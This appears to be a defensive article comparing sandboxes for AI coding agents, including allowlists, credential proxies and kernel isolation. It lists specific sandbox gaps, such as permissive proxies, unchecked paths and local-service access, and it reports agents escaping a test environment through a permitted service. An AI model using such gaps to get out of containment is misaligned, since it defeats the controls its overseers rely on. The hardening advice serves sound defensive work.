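All these sandboxes start by refusing most things, but some gaps still allow access. If a user turns off Claude Code's permission checks, its proxy allows hosts that aren't on the allowlist unless the user has also made the list strict. When Claude Code looks for a secret inside a file and finds nothing that matches the expected pattern, it prints a warning but leaves the real file readable by default.

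OpenShell blocks connections to unlisted hosts, but if a rule for a permitted host omits the web protocol to inspect, the proxy forwards requests without checking their method or path. nono-py used to ignore misspelled restrictions, according to the security advisory GHSA-m8j6-rc5x-wv36.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime handles the same kind of mistake better. It does not start if its settings file is invalid. If there is no settings file, it starts with no network access and almost nowhere to write, so the user soon notices that something is wrong.

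#### Setup and delay

Anthropic rates the setup effort as minimal for the built-in sandbox on a Mac, low for the built-in sandbox on Linux and for its sandbox runtime, medium for a ready-made development container, and high for a virtual machine. The high rating fits a virtual machine that the developer has to build, but seems too pessimistic for Docker Sandboxes, which supplies most of the virtual machine. nolabs claims "zero setup" for nono. That is believable for an agent with a published profile, but not for the tool policies in the pull-request example, which somebody has to write and test.

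The delays that sandboxes add are mostly small compared with the time a model takes to answer. CaMeL is slower and completes fewer tasks. Its stricter control over data may justify these drawbacks for an assistant with access to payments or confidential email, but few developers would accept them for fixing a test.

### Allowed destinations are part of the boundary

A program at an allowed network destination acts on the agent's requests, often with access that the agent lacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment through a service they were permitted to reach. People usually draw the boundary around the machine or the process, though, and treat the network allowlist as a set of exceptions.

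GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that whoever controls an allowed service can reach everything that service can reach. If a sandbox can contact only an internal package server, but that server can contact the whole internet, an attacker who takes over the server can do so too. This goes further than the confused deputy problem, because the service may have followed its rules correctly until a flaw let the attacker change them.

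For a company that lets agents download packages from its own server, GitLab's advice comes down to isolation and monitoring:

- Block the parts of the service that a download doesn't need, such as administration, configuration and the renewal of login tokens.
- Let the server contact only the package registries it serves.
- Watch for connections that stay open, large outgoing transfers and repeated requests for packages that don't exist.
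- Protect the server as if it were open to the public internet, even if only internal machines can reach it.

The service's credentials should also be narrow. A package server that only needs read access shouldn't hold a key that can publish packages or manage other machines, because an attacker who takes over the server can do whatever its key allows.

Monitoring is probably easier for a package server than for a coding agent's general traffic. Most package downloads look alike, but an agent may contact an unfamiliar site because its task has changed. Monitoring tends to detect a leak after it has started, so it can't replace limits on what the service can reach.

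Claude Code has a setting for Macs that lets sandboxed commands connect to services on the same machine. A developer may turn it on to test a website, but it also lets commands reach every other service listening there. Anthropic warns that a command can use a service without a login, such as a debugger, to act outside the sandbox. OpenShell's network rules always block the local addresses these services use, which is safer but less convenient for web development.

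A credential proxy is also an allowed service, and it holds real keys. Docker's credential flaw showed that such a proxy can send a key to the wrong place even when the microVM works correctly. The proxy therefore needs the same safeguards as other allowed services: keys with few permissions, fixed destinations, and a log of each key use.

OpenAI limits its own staff's use of Codex in a similar way. Its network policy permits expected destinations, blocks known unwanted ones and requires approval for the rest. The agent reads web pages from OpenAI's cache, so it doesn't have to contact many sites directly, but OpenAI then has to protect the cache as well.

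### Shared or separate kernels

NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but doesn't list it as a mandatory control. Some developers would refuse to run an agent without one, while others prefer a sandbox that shares the host's kernel because they are more likely to keep using it.

nolabs makes convenience central to its case for nono, which needs no container, virtual machine or background service. This matters because a sandbox that people turn off protects nothing. The pull-request example also supports the shared-kernel side. The attack doesn't use a kernel flaw, and the policies for individual tools limit the GitHub token more tightly than a microVM does on its own. The published flaws in nono and Docker Sandboxes point the same way, since most of them involved rules, shared files or credentials rather than the kernel.

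However, convenience matters less than it seems. Most people in the SideKernel survey who had never used a sandbox had not considered one, and a microVM built into the agent could reach them too.

The best argument for a separate kernel is that one flaw in a shared kernel can defeat every file and network rule at once. If the agent is already hostile, as Prasakis assumes, giving it direct access to the host's kernel is a large risk, however good the profile is. Most attacks so far haven't needed a kernel flaw, but GitLab expects models to get better at finding and combining flaws, so that record may not be reassuring for long.

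A developer who supervises an agent on familiar code can reasonably use a shared kernel if the sandbox hides the home directory and permits few network destinations. The case for a separate kernel is much stronger when an agent runs unattended, reads text from strangers or shares a machine with other people's data. Anthropic says its built-in sandbox is not enough by itself for fully unattended work. It does accept its sandbox runtime for that purpose, although the runtime still shares the host's kernel.

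Developers can also combine the two by running nono or Claude Code's command sandbox inside a virtual machine. This takes more work to set up, and both layers still need narrow network rules.
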